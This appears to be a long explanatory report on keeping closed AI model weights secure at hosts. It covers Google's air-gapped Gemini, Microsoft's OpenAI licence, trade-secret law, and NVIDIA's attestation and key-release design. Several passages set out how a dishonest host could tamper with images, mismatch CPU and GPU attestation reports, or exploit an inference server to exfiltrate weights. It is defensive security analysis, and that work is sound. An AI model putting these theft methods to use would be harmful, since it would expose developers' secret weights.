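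This makes the arrangement more like an ordinary cloud service than a delivery of software. The customer provides the room, and Google's operators administer the machines. By contrast, Los Alamos itself runs Venado, the computer that hosts OpenAI's model. Google's approach should keep the weights away from the customer's ordinary staff, because they can only send requests and have no file to copy. It also requires Google to have trusted people at every site, some of whom would presumably need security clearances. The terms don't specify who these people are or whether they work there permanently.

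The ban on downloading is a contractual promise by the customer, so it doesn't physically stop a guard or technician from removing a drive. Google evidently knows this, since the same terms require customers to control access to the rooms and hardware that hold its models.

Fine-tuned models create a further difficulty. Under the terms, Google owns the rights in a fine-tuned Google model, but only the customer may use it, and Google may not access it without the customer's permission. Because the file contains Google's secret weights, altered by the customer's training data, each side has a reason to keep the other away from it. Confidential computing could in principle protect both sides, while the terms rely on each keeping its word.

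The terms contain nothing about attestation. SiliconANGLE's report of confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs was about the platform in general. Google has not publicly explained who checks an air-gapped machine, which reference values they check it against, or who holds the key to the weights, though it may well share those details with government customers. Based on public information, the air-gapped version seems to be protected mainly by Google's operators and the customer's physical security, and possibly also by confidential computing.

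### Cirrascale's disappearing model

Cirrascale's offer comes with the most dramatic security claims, all from one interview with its chief executive, Dave Driggers. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the product is a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. Google certifies the server but doesn't own it, and it can be housed in Cirrascale's data centres or the customer's own. Driggers expected general availability in June or July 2026, but it is unclear whether Cirrascale met that date.

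Driggers said that the weights exist only in volatile memory: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." He also said that the server shuts down and records a marker after any violation of confidential computing. The machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before it can be used again.

The claim about memory fits poorly with the hardware Google documents. The connected version has six 15.36-terabyte drives, about 92 terabytes in total, to store data for the confidential virtual machines that serve Gemini. Google doesn't say whether that data includes the weights. But if the weights existed only in memory, a connected server would have to download them again after every power cut or lost heartbeat. A fully disconnected server couldn't download them, so a brief power cut would leave a hospital or ministry without its model until somebody brought a new copy.

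A more plausible reading is that the *readable* weights exist only in memory and an encrypted copy stays on the drives. This would be a sensible design and is close to what Driggers said, but a thief who pulled the plug would still have the encrypted file. Cirrascale's server may also differ from the one Google documents, and neither company has published enough to confirm either explanation.

The marker is harder still to assess. Google mentions nothing like it in its documentation for the connected version, and tells customers whose attestation fails to contact their Google representative. That sounds like a fault that Google can fix on site. Driggers might have been describing a feature that Google does not publicize, or loosely describing what happens when a machine fails attestation and cannot get its key. Any such marker would also depend on what the server can detect. A switch on the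 lid would detect someone opening the case, and attestation would detect altered startup software, but a probe that only reads traffic on the memory bus might trigger neither.

VentureBeat went further than Driggers, writing that even physical possession of the hardware doesn't give access to the model. Nothing in Google's or Cirrascale's publications supports a claim that strong, and NVIDIA's threat model for such deployments excludes physical attacks.

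It is also unclear how Cirrascale's server is checked when it is air-gapped. In Sambi's account, the air-gapped version uses hardware that Google supplies, and the connected version uses the customer's. Cirrascale's server resembles the connected version in almost every respect: it is a single Dell machine with eight GPUs, Google's certification and confidential computing. Yet the documented connected version shuts down after half an hour offline. A Cirrascale server that never contacts Google must therefore use some other form of attestation or do without continuous checks. Driggers said that the server needs a connection, possibly a private one, only to load a new model, and that customers who can't allow even that get a replacement server.

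Cirrascale (2026) offered both connected and fully air-gapped deployments in its press release for the launch, but did not mention the volatile memory or the marker. According to the press release and Cirrascale's product page, the service runs in Cirrascale's own data centres. If most of the servers stay there, the customer never gets the chance to open one, and the marker matters mainly as a defence against Cirrascale's staff. But Cirrascale is also one of the places where a disabled machine can be fixed.

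Driggers described the model as "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing. On launch day, however, the only new models Google announced for connected customers were from the Flash line. If Cirrascale's server runs the same models, customers may well get a complete version of Flash, which is not Google's strongest model.

### A year without Google

Google's next plan would considerably reduce its control. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reports that Google wants to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a separate cloud for European companies and public bodies that worry about depending on an American supplier. Local partners run this cloud and can keep it going for up to 12 months after losing all contact with Google. In extreme circumstances, they can also block Google's updates.

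These customers mainly want independence from Google, but that independence puts the weights at risk, because a partner that can operate for a year without Google could also keep running Gemini after Google wanted it to stop. The connected version, by contrast, halts half an hour after losing its connection. Google could in principle let Gemini run disconnected for less time than the rest of the platform, but a customer who bought the service to be safe from a cut-off would have good reason to object.

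Google will also let customers or partners hold the root encryption keys outside its infrastructure. Those keys protect the customers' data. The weights would need separate keys that the partner doesn't control. Google has not announced who would hold these separate keys or when Gemini will be available.

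## Setting the contract with the host

If a local partner runs Gemini for a year without contact with Google, Google will depend heavily on the contract that partner signed. Developers depend on the contract at every other site too, though to a lesser degree. Attestation can show that approved software is running on a genuine chip, but not whether the host has a right to keep a backup, train the model further, or carry on after its subscription lapses. It also doesn't cover the guards, repair engineers and subcontractors around the machine. The contract has to settle who may hold, copy, modify or inspect the weights, for how long, and what the developer can do if the host breaches the terms.

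The contract's terms depend in large part on bargaining power. A ministry that buys Gemini gets roughly what Google's standard terms allow, whereas Microsoft, which helped finance OpenAI for years, has rights to the models themselves.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement that extended Microsoft's intellectual-property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft's rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end earlier. Microsoft keeps its rights to model architecture, model weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, which the companies do not count as research.

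There is probably an exception for models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use, because the announcement classes those as research. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would not get the weights of some models, which may be these. For the rest, the companies' own wording is a better guide than Fortune's report.

Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could previously decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early to escape the partnership. Under the October agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced an amendment that made the terms depend even less on AGI.

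| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, including models made after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Licence still runs through 2032 |
| Weights, architecture, code for running and fine-tuning | Microsoft keeps its rights | Not mentioned |
| Research methods and internal-only models | Rights last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
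| Exclusivity | Microsoft's IP rights, and Azure's right to offer OpenAI's API, are exclusive until AGI | Licence is non-exclusive, and OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a cap |

The April announcement describes an amendment, so the terms it leaves out presumably still apply. If so, a verified declaration of AGI would now end Microsoft's research rights but change little else. Microsoft would keep its licence to the models, including later and more capable ones.

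Besides running OpenAI's models, Microsoft seems free for most purposes to learn from OpenAI's work while developing competing models. The October announcement allows for Microsoft using OpenAI's IP to build its own AGI, but limits the computing power of such models until someone declares AGI. Those limits were well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

Neither company has published the contract itself, so it is unclear where Microsoft keeps its copies, whether it may pass them to subcontractors, and whether it must delete them when the licence ends.

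Azure's exclusive rights limited how many other companies might receive a copy of the weights. Now that those rights have ended, OpenAI can use any cloud, which is good for its business but bad for security because it has more hosts to watch.

The events before the amendment also suggest how companies this dependent on each other enforce their contracts. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon's cloud division became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI insisted in a joint statement that the October terms still stood. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, observes that Microsoft took no legal action,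 and within months Microsoft and OpenAI had rewritten the terms that were an obstacle to the Amazon deal.

### Encrypting weights that the host may lawfully hold

Encryption can't keep the weights from a company that is entitled to them. If Microsoft is allowed to run and fine-tune OpenAI's models by itself, it needs either the decryption keys or machines that will receive those keys.

But Microsoft's licence does not extend to every administrator in its data centres. A key-release policy can limit readable copies of the weights to confidential virtual machines running agreed software, so an engineer who steals a drive gets only ciphertext. Microsoft has reason to want this too, because a leak would make its licence less valuable.

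How much more protection encryption provides depends on who holds the keys. If OpenAI holds them, it has a record of every key release and could refuse to release a key for a model outside the licence, though refusing one for a licensed model would probably put OpenAI in breach. If Microsoft holds them, encryption still guards against outsiders and most employees, but Microsoft's management can change the policy for releasing keys at any time. The companies haven't disclosed which arrangement they use. In either case, encryption no longer protects a copy of the weights once Microsoft has lawfully taken it out of the protected machine, for example to train another model from it.

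### What is public about Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing details how its partners finance it but gives much less detail about those partners' rights to Claude.

Amazon and Google have little formal power over Anthropic as shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Amazon could not vote itself access to the weights with either of the stakes reported for it. Mint gives a cap of 12 percent, while Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, citing TechCrunch, gives 14.7 percent after the listing.

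The cloud companies also have commercial power over Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 by selling Claude to their own cloud customers. Anthropic must also spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that these ties could create conflicts of interest, and that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms. A partner that supplies both the computers and the customers has leverage to ask for generous terms on the weights, but the article's figures don't show that Amazon or Google has done so.

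The contracts that would answer the question are missing from the public record. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits attached to the filing. They include financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip company Broadcom, as well as a chip lease and two office leases, but Rijo lists no contract for hosting or licensing Claude. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, including prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding.

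Anthropic, Amazon and Google have not disclosed whether Amazon or Google may inspect Claude's weights, modify them, use them to improve their own models, or keep a copy when the partnership ends, or what either would owe Anthropic after a leak. AWS must have permission to make at least one copy, for its Bedrock deployment accounts. No public document gives Amazon or Google a licence like Microsoft's, but one could still exist, because American securities rules let companies leave some contracts made in the ordinary course of business out of their filings.

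Filings don't reliably identify the hosts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business ties. Both sides named only four of them. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company that reported the relationship in its filings but does not appear in Anthropic's prospectus.

Mint reports that Anthropic can't cancel its contract with AWS unless Amazon commits a material breach. If Amazon lost or misused Claude's weights, Anthropic would want to leave, but it might still owe billions unless the contract treated that as a material breach. A developer negotiating such a deal should have the contract state explicitly that losing or misusing the weights is a material breach.

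### Google's terms for customers without rights of their own

Google sets much clearer terms for customers of its air-gapped platform. In the version last changed on 22 April 2026, Google Cloud classifies all its models as confidential information and specifies how the customer must protect them.

| Subject | What Google requires | What these terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Designated persons | Access only for a reasonable number of employees or agents who need it to deploy or maintain the service | Background checks, nationality, a maximum number |
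| Digital security | Access controls and logs, limits on external storage devices, vulnerability scans, firewalls, intrusion detection | Any named security standard, confidential computing |
| Physical security | Secured rooms, surveillance, registered and escorted visitors, custody records for hardware and storage | Tamper detection, how long to keep the records |
| Incident notice | Prompt notice after the customer becomes aware of a breach, then containment and cooperation | A deadline in hours |
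| Verification | Whatever the main agreement provides under "Reporting Verification" | What Google may inspect, and how often |
| Breach | Google may immediately suspend or end use of its models | Any sum the customer must pay |

These duties cover every closed model Google trained, and some make more sense for smaller models than for Gemini. The digital-security clause is written as though designated persons may copy, download or modify the models. For Gemini, the ban on licensing and downloading overrides this, because it applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary". Customers can also export some models they have fine-tuned and run them as licensed software where the service permits it, but the same ban appears to rule this out for Gemini.

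The terms also prohibit reverse engineering and extracting any component of a model. Google can suspend the service if it suspects a customer of doing either, but it can suspend for poor security only if there is an actual breach. Being able to act on suspicion helps Google because it may see signs of attempted extraction long before it can prove anything.

Most of the security duties are precautions that a competent data centre would take anyway, but their vagueness is a weakness. A bank and an intelligence agency might interpret "reasonable" measures differently, and the developer and the customer could find themselves arguing over the meaning only after the weights had been stolen. Theduty to report a breach begins when the customer becomes aware of it, so it doesn't cover a theft the customer never notices.

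Suspension is also weaker in practice at an air-gapped site, because Google can't switch the model off remotely. Its operators have to do it on the customer's premises, in a room the customer controls. Even if they succeed, suspension stops the customer's service but does nothing about a copy of the weights already taken off-site.

Google adds a clause on ownership for government customers. When the US Defense Department pays a company to write software, procurement rules can give the government unlimited rights to the result, including the right to pass it on. Google avoids this by selling its models as commercial products, for which the same rules generally limit agencies to the licence that ordinary customers get. The terms also state that the government gets no other rights unless the agreement provides for them. The clause is valuable protection if a procurement officer assumes that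 the state owns whatever it has paid for, but it does not stop a government from using other legal powers.

### Suing for stolen weights

A developer in the United States would most likely sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Closed weights should meet this definition. Google's locks, logs and escorts therefore also help it show a court that it took reasonable measures, even when the weights were in someone else's building.

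The developer also needs the contract to expressly ban reverse engineering, because the Act does not treat it as in itself an improper way to learn a secret. A host that had promised nothing could argue that it merely studied a machine it lawfully possessed.

Copyright is a less certain basis for a claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by AI, a federal appeals court held that US copyright requires a human author. It is debatable whether model weights have one, since a training program computes them.

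Courts can award the owner's losses and the thief's gains, plus extra damages of up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera*, engineers left Motorola for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, and took thousands of confidential files around 2008. Motorola sued in 2017, and in 2024 an appeals court upheld about $407 million under the Act, consisting of $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in extra damages.

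Sostav reports that Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion at its listing. Motorola's award is 0.03 percent of that. The comparison is crude, because a company is worth more than one model's weights and a court would base its award on the actual losses. But the host's ability to pay does limit what a developer can recover. Amazon or Google could pay one percent of $1.4 trillion, which is $14 billion, but a small hosting firm could not. A contract can fix a sum in advance, but American courts won't enforce it if they find that it punishes the host instead of estimating the loss.

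Money also arrives late. Seven years passed between Motorola's lawsuit and the appeal ruling, long enough for a leading model to become badly outdated. An injunction, a court order to stop using the weights, can come much faster. It works against a host with a name, an address and assets within the court's reach, but is of little use if the copy has gone to an unknown buyer or a foreign intelligence service. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic names states and company insiders among the likely thieves.

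An insider who steals trade secrets can at least go to prison. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. Ding began copying the files in 2022, and Google found out in late 2023.

Suing a government host is harder. The federal trade-secret statute exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government bodies, so OpenAI might be unable to use it against Los Alamos. It could instead claim compensation under the Constitution for the taking of its property. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property for this purpose. Monsanto had a claim for pesticide data it gave the government while the law expressly guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it submitted without that guarantee. A developer should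 therefore get the government's promise of secrecy in writing before the weights arrive. Even then, it could expect compensation, but the weights might not become secret again.

### Orders from the host's government

The law may also require a host to hand over data. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland, and Microsoft fought it as far as the Supreme Court. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American cloud providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, wherever they store it. The Act also covers information relating to a customer other than emails, and a developer's stored model could plausibly fall within it, even if the American company hosting the model keeps the weights in a European data centre.

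Laws in other countries let authorities demand decryption or the keys themselves. Under section 69 of India's Information Technology Act, the government can order whoever is in charge of a computer to help decrypt information on it, on grounds that include defence and public order. This matters to Google, which offers its on-premises platform in India. In Britain, section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act lets authorities demand that a key holder decrypt the data or, in some cases, surrender the key.

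A contract cannot override such laws, but it can require the host to tell the developer about an order unless the law forbids it, to challenge the order where there are grounds, and to hand over no more than it must. These promises are worth having, though a secret order may prevent the host from telling the developer.

Keeping the key with an organisation in another country probably gives more protection. A host that has only the encrypted weights cannot hand over a usable copy, and the government would need a separate way to compel the key holder. The protection is incomplete while the model is running, because the government might order the host to help attack the machine.

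Governments can also apply pressure without demanding data. Hindustan Times reports that in February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over its limits on military use of Claude. A California judge ruled for Anthropic, a judge in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case, and both sides are appealing. A cloud company with large government contracts could face similar pressure over a model it hosts and might comply sooner than the developer would.

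### When the host fails or changes hands

If a host goes bankrupt, people the developer doesn't know may take control of the machines. When the British data-centre company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked customers for nearly £1 million to keep the facilities running while they arranged to recover their data. A developer can tolerate losing the encrypted weights stored on such machines, but it faces a greater risk if the host can still decrypt them or if somebody sells the hardware with readable weights on it.

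American bankruptcy law limits what the developer can do if the host files for bankruptcy. The filing automatically stops most attempts to take property from the host without the court's permission. The law also generally disregards clauses that end a contract merely because one side has become insolvent. An exception covers some contracts that the host can't transfer without the other side's consent. These often include non-exclusive patent and copyright licences, but courts disagree about how far the exception protects the owner.

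*Institut Pasteur v. Cambridge Biotech* (1997) shows how a licence can end up under a competitor's control. Cambridge Biotech, a bankrupt American company, held licences to patents owned by the French Institut Pasteur and planned to leave bankruptcy by selling all its shares to a direct competitor of Pasteur. The court let it keep the licences because the company was still the licensee, even under a new owner. But in *In re Catapult Entertainment* (1999), a court in another part of the country refused to let a bankrupt company keep its patent licences without the patent owner's consent.

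The same problem can arise when a healthy host is sold. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that Roche's purchase of a company did not violate a ban on transferring one of that company's contracts, because the company survived the merger as a subsidiary. If a developer forbids only "assignment", a competitor could therefore gain control of the weights by buying the host, without any breach. The developer needs a clause that lets it stop releasing keys when the host's ownership changes. If the host is already in bankruptcy, the developer may need the bankruptcy court's permission to use that clause.

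## Releasing the weights only to verified machines

A clause that lets the developer stop releasing keys protects the weights only if the model can't start without a key. NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' own machines, last updated on 1 June 2026, is the fullest public description of how to arrange this through attestation and key release. The design is easiest to follow at a site with a permanent network connection, where a remote service can check the machine every time it starts.

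### The procedure step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events, and NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the faults and tampering that a finished site must refuse. Together they show who acts at each step, what a dishonest host could substitute, and what would detect the substitution.

1. *Build and sign the guest image.* The developer packs an operating system, the GPU driver and the program that serves the model into one disk image, the guest image, and signs it. The host stores this image and could add a program that copies the weights. The altered image would produce different measurements at startup, so it would get no key.
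2. *Encrypt the weights.* The developer encrypts the model file and lodges the key in a key store, with a policy that sets the conditions for releasing it. The host could swap or corrupt the file. The file's recorded fingerprint and signature would expose this.
3. *Register the reference values.* The developer gives the approved measurements to the verifier, the service that will check the machine's reports. The host could try to add measurements of its own. No chip would catch this, because a machine running the host's software would then match the list. Only the verifier's access controls and audit log can prevent or reveal it.
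4. *Launch.* The host prepares the firmware, puts the GPUs into confidential mode and starts the confidential virtual machine (CVM). It could leave a protection off or start the CVM with different virtual firmware. NVIDIA's tests require a refusal if the firmware, kernel, disk image or even the number of virtual processors differs from the approved build.
5. *Issue a nonce.* The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Without it, the host could record a good report, change the software and send the old report again.
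6. *Collect the evidence.* A program inside the CVM obtains signed reports from the CPU and the GPU, tied to the nonce. The host could attach a GPU with confidential mode off, which the GPU's report would reveal. It could also try to pass off a report from a different GPU, which is harder to catch.
7. *Verify.* The verifier checks the signatures, compares the measurements with the reference values and looks for revoked certificates. A host that controls the network could block the revocation data, hoping that the verifier would carry on without it. NVIDIA's tests require attestation to fail if this data is missing or out of date.
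8. *Release the key.* A program called the key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key into the CVM. The host could try to put itself at the other end of the connection. NVIDIA specifies a "secure channel", and the developer should make sure that the attestation report identifies the CVM's end of it.
9. *Decrypt and serve.* The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads them into the GPUs and begins accepting requests. The host could try to attach a debugger or save a copy of the CVM's memory. The first attempt should fail, and the second should produce only ciphertext.

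The hardware handles much of the verification, but the reference values and the release policy are ordinary data on a server. An attacker who can edit them could get the weights released to an unapproved machine without defeating the chip's protections.

### Why the two reports must be bound together

The CPU's report covers the software inside the CVM, including the software that controls the GPU, and the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings. Neither report covers what the other does, so the verifier needs both and must confirm that they describe the same machine.

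Suppose a host has two servers. On the first, the CVM runs approved software, but the GPU's confidential mode is off. On the second, the GPU is in confidential mode. If the verifier checked the reports separately, the host could submit the CPU report from the first server and the GPU report from the second. Both reports are genuine, so the first server would get the key, and its CVM would load the weights into an unprotected GPU unless its own software prevented this.

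Putting the same nonce in both reports proves that both are new, but not that they came from the same server, because a host could pass one nonce to two servers. The approved software provides a stronger link. Once the CPU's report has established that this software is running inside the CVM, the verifier can rely on it to get the second report from the GPU that the software is using. Engineers call the combined check composite attestation.

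The security firm CENSUS had to build this link by hand because Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU together did not work on its test machines, due to compatibility problems. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes the tests, which CENSUS ran on Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs. Google then offered these machines only in a private preview.

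CENSUS instead ran a small server inside the CVM. The server created a certificate and put the certificate's fingerprint into the CPU's report, along with a nonce from the client. After checking that report, the client connected only to a server with the same certificate, so it knew it had reached the same CVM. It received the GPU's attestation result over this connection and only then sent its workload. The method's one weakness is that the CVM chose the nonce for the GPU's report, so the client had to trust the CVM's software to ensure that the GPU's report was new.

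CENSUS also found that a correct GPU report does not guarantee that the driver, the program in the CVM that controls the GPU, can be trusted. A malicious driver could interfere while the CPU and GPU set up their encrypted session. To prevent this, the CPU's measurements must cover the driver, and NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* includes drivers among the components measured at startup.

These tests date from early 2025 and used preview machines. NVIDIA now lists composite attestation as supported in a version of its design for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. A developer should still test its own site with mismatched reports, because NVIDIA's published acceptance tests don't include that case.

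### Who runs the verifier and the key store

NVIDIA's example uses two Fortanix products. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, Confidential Computing Manager checks the attestation reports, and Data Security Manager stores and releases the keys. Other products could do the same work, and the Kubernetes version uses Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker.

Who runs these services matters more than which product they use. In NVIDIA's flow, the developer uploads its key to a key store on the customer's premises. Fortanix can also run both services in its own cloud, an option NVIDIA mentions for trials and managed services. In either case, NVIDIA lets the developer control the policy for the model's key and the customer control the infrastructure.

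That division is difficult to enforce if the customer's staff administer the server that holds the policy. At a connected site, the developer would do better to run the key store itself or appoint a company that doesn't answer to the customer. It can then see every request for the key and refuse later ones, but the model can't restart during a network outage. Offline sites have to keep the key closer to the machine.

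CENSUS compares a remote key store with a CVM that makes its own key and seals it to a virtual security chip. The sealed key works without a network, but nobody outside can revoke it. This might suit a company protecting its own disk, but for closed weights, the ability to revoke keys is the main reason for having a key-release service.

The developer also has to decide whose verification results to accept. Intel offers a service that checks the CVM, and NVIDIA offers one that compares the GPU's evidence with measurements NVIDIA has published. These services are convenient, but each is another party to trust. CENSUS warns that a client that accepts the Intel service's signed result without comparing it with the original report is trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a related bug during its tests and reported it to Intel.

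A developer with valuable weights should probably run its own verifier, which can download the chip makers' certificates and compare the measurements. The developer must still trust the chip makers, but a mistake in their online services is less likely to release the key.

### How strict the policy should be

The policy can require exact versions of the firmware and driver, or accept any version above a minimum. An exact list is safer because it excludes software that the developer hasn't tested. It can also prevent failures. When CENSUS installed a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified, the CVM crashed.

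However, the host's routine maintenance can stop the model, and strict checks can reject sound machines. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a known fault in which GPU attestation reports a mismatch in measurement record 9. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix, and Google's workaround begins with fully stopping the machine. A developer under pressure to restore service might tell the verifier to ignore that record, but an attacker could then change whatever the record covers without being detected.

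A match with the reference values proves less if nobody can inspect the software behind them. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's report-signing program from source and got the expected measurement. It couldn't do this for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates CVMs, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it. Google did not publish the source code for its CVM firmware. For self-hosted machines, NVIDIA's example uses OVMF, open-source firmware that the developer can build itself.

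Updates need approval before the host installs them. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires that any new firmware, driver or guest image be tested, and that the verifier have the new reference values before it releases production keys. NVIDIA's acceptance tests use a sample key that protects nothing valuable, so a mistake during testing doesn't expose the weights.

NVIDIA also tells operators to preserve the old values in case they need to return to an earlier image. This helps if an update breaks the model, but if the update fixed a security flaw, the host could start the earlier image, pass attestation and exploit the flaw. The developer should keep the old values on file but remove them from the release policy once the new image works.

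### What happens when a check fails

If any check fails, the key stays in the store and the model doesn't start. This is the right response to a tampered image, but an expired certificate or a key store outage also keeps the model from starting. NVIDIA therefore wants the cause of each refusal reported, such as a changed measurement or an unavailable key store, so the host's staff can fix it.

A hospital that depends on the model won't accept many such failures. Running a second key store with the same policy would be safer than letting the customer bypass the check in an emergency, since a dishonest host could fake an emergency.

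According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup. If the developer disables the key later, a model that is already running keeps its weights in memory and continues to answer until the CVM restarts, when decryption fails. To stop it sooner, the developer needs repeated checks, such as the heartbeat Google uses for Gemini.

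### The guest image and its weakest program

Attestation confirms that the approved software is running, but that software can still be unsafe. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, which concerns models in training, warns that putting an application in a CVM doesn't by itself protect the model. NVIDIA makes the developer responsible for hardening the guest image, mostly by removing things from it.

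The image should contain the inference server (the program that receives requests and runs the model), the attestation software, the GPU libraries and little else. NVIDIA disables remote login. If a host's administrator could log in, the processor would decrypt memory for them as it does for any user of the CVM. The Kubernetes version also blocks the host from running its own commands inside the CVM, which administrators of ordinary Kubernetes systems can do.

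In NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, requests enter through a "narrow HTTPS endpoint" open only to approved callers. The firewall also limits outgoing connections to a few services, such as the key store. But NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the firewall rules to the platform operator and the security team. On a customer's premises, these may be the people the developer is worried about, so the developer should build the same restrictions into the guest image.

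The inference server is the most dangerous part of the image because it handles outsiders' requests and has access to the readable weights. If it mishandles a malformed request in a way that lets the sender run their own code, that code runs inside the CVM, so the processor decrypts memory for it too. The code can then read the weights and send them out disguised as ordinary answers. The memory encryption still works correctly, and the attestation report still matches because the flaw was in the approved image from the start.

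A host that is also the customer is well placed to find such a flaw, because it can send unlimited requests and the developer may see none of them. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the server small and separating the code that reads requests from the code that handles the weights. It also has to fix flaws quickly and withdraw approval from the old image after each fix.

### What protection costs in speed

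The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the server's configuration, and Asad and Grunseid explained why with a benchmark in June 2026. They used the same disks and model files in every run on a server with eight B200 GPUs, and changed only the GPUs' confidential mode and the CVM's protection.

Much of the cost comes from starting jobs on the GPU. As a model writes an answer, the CPU sends the GPU a stream of small jobs, and Asad and Grunseid found that starting each one took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. The added time for each step of the answer is therefore roughly

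added time = number of jobs × 12 microseconds

vLLM, a common serving program, sent about 185 jobs per step, so the predicted delay was about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, and the model produced a third fewer tokens per second. Bundling the jobs removes most of this slowdown. In a synthetic test, it cut the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected time.

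Confidential mode can also make the GPU wait while the CPU collects each new token. An 8-billion-parameter model running on unmodified SGLang, another serving program, lost 34 to 39 percent of its speed this way. With modified software, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1 percent in most tests and 6.5 percent in the worst. The models differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the largest losses come from software that operators can fix.

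Encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows the model down, and software can reduce the slowdown but not remove it. The effect is greatest while the model reads the prompt, so requests with short answers are slowed proportionally more. On MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, the slowdown was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048 tokens. Most results for this model come from single runs, and results vary by about 2 percentage points between runs.

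NVIDIA ran its own comparison on newer B300 GPUs.

| | Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Main large model | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters |
| Serving software | Modified SGLang | Modified SGLang |
| What varied | Prompt length, answer length, number of simultaneous requests | Prompt length, number of simultaneous requests |
| Loss of speed | From none measurable to 14.4% | 1.0% to 7.5% |
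| 1,024-token prompts and answers, 32 requests at once | 5.2% and 7.0% in two tests | 6.3% |
| Headline | 1 to 3% loss when configured well | 98% of unprotected speed |

NVIDIA's headline is more favorable than its overall results. Only two of the 14 combinations it tested lost 2 percent or less, and the average loss was 3.9 percent. However, the two teams' figures agree closely under similar conditions, even though the models and GPUs differ. For a well-configured server, it seems reasonable to plan for a loss of about 5 percent, or more if most answers are short. At 5 percent, a customer who needs 20 servers without protection would need about 21 with it.

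Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting a CVM takes, and NVIDIA gives no figure for either.

### A 600 GB model from delivery to first answer

Suppose a developer ships a 600 GB model to a hospital whose server has an Intel CPU and eight B200 GPUs. Fortanix runs the verifier and the key store in its cloud. The hardware NVIDIA used to validate its design with Fortanix had eight GPUs with 96 GB each, but NVIDIA's configuration profile appears to assign only one GPU to each CVM, which wouldn't provide enough GPU memory for this model. With B200s, one CVM can use all eight GPUs.

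| Key | Who or what creates it | What it does | Where it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-signing key | Developer | Signs the guest image | With the developer |
| Model key | Developer | Encrypts and decrypts the weights | Key store, then the CVM's private memory |
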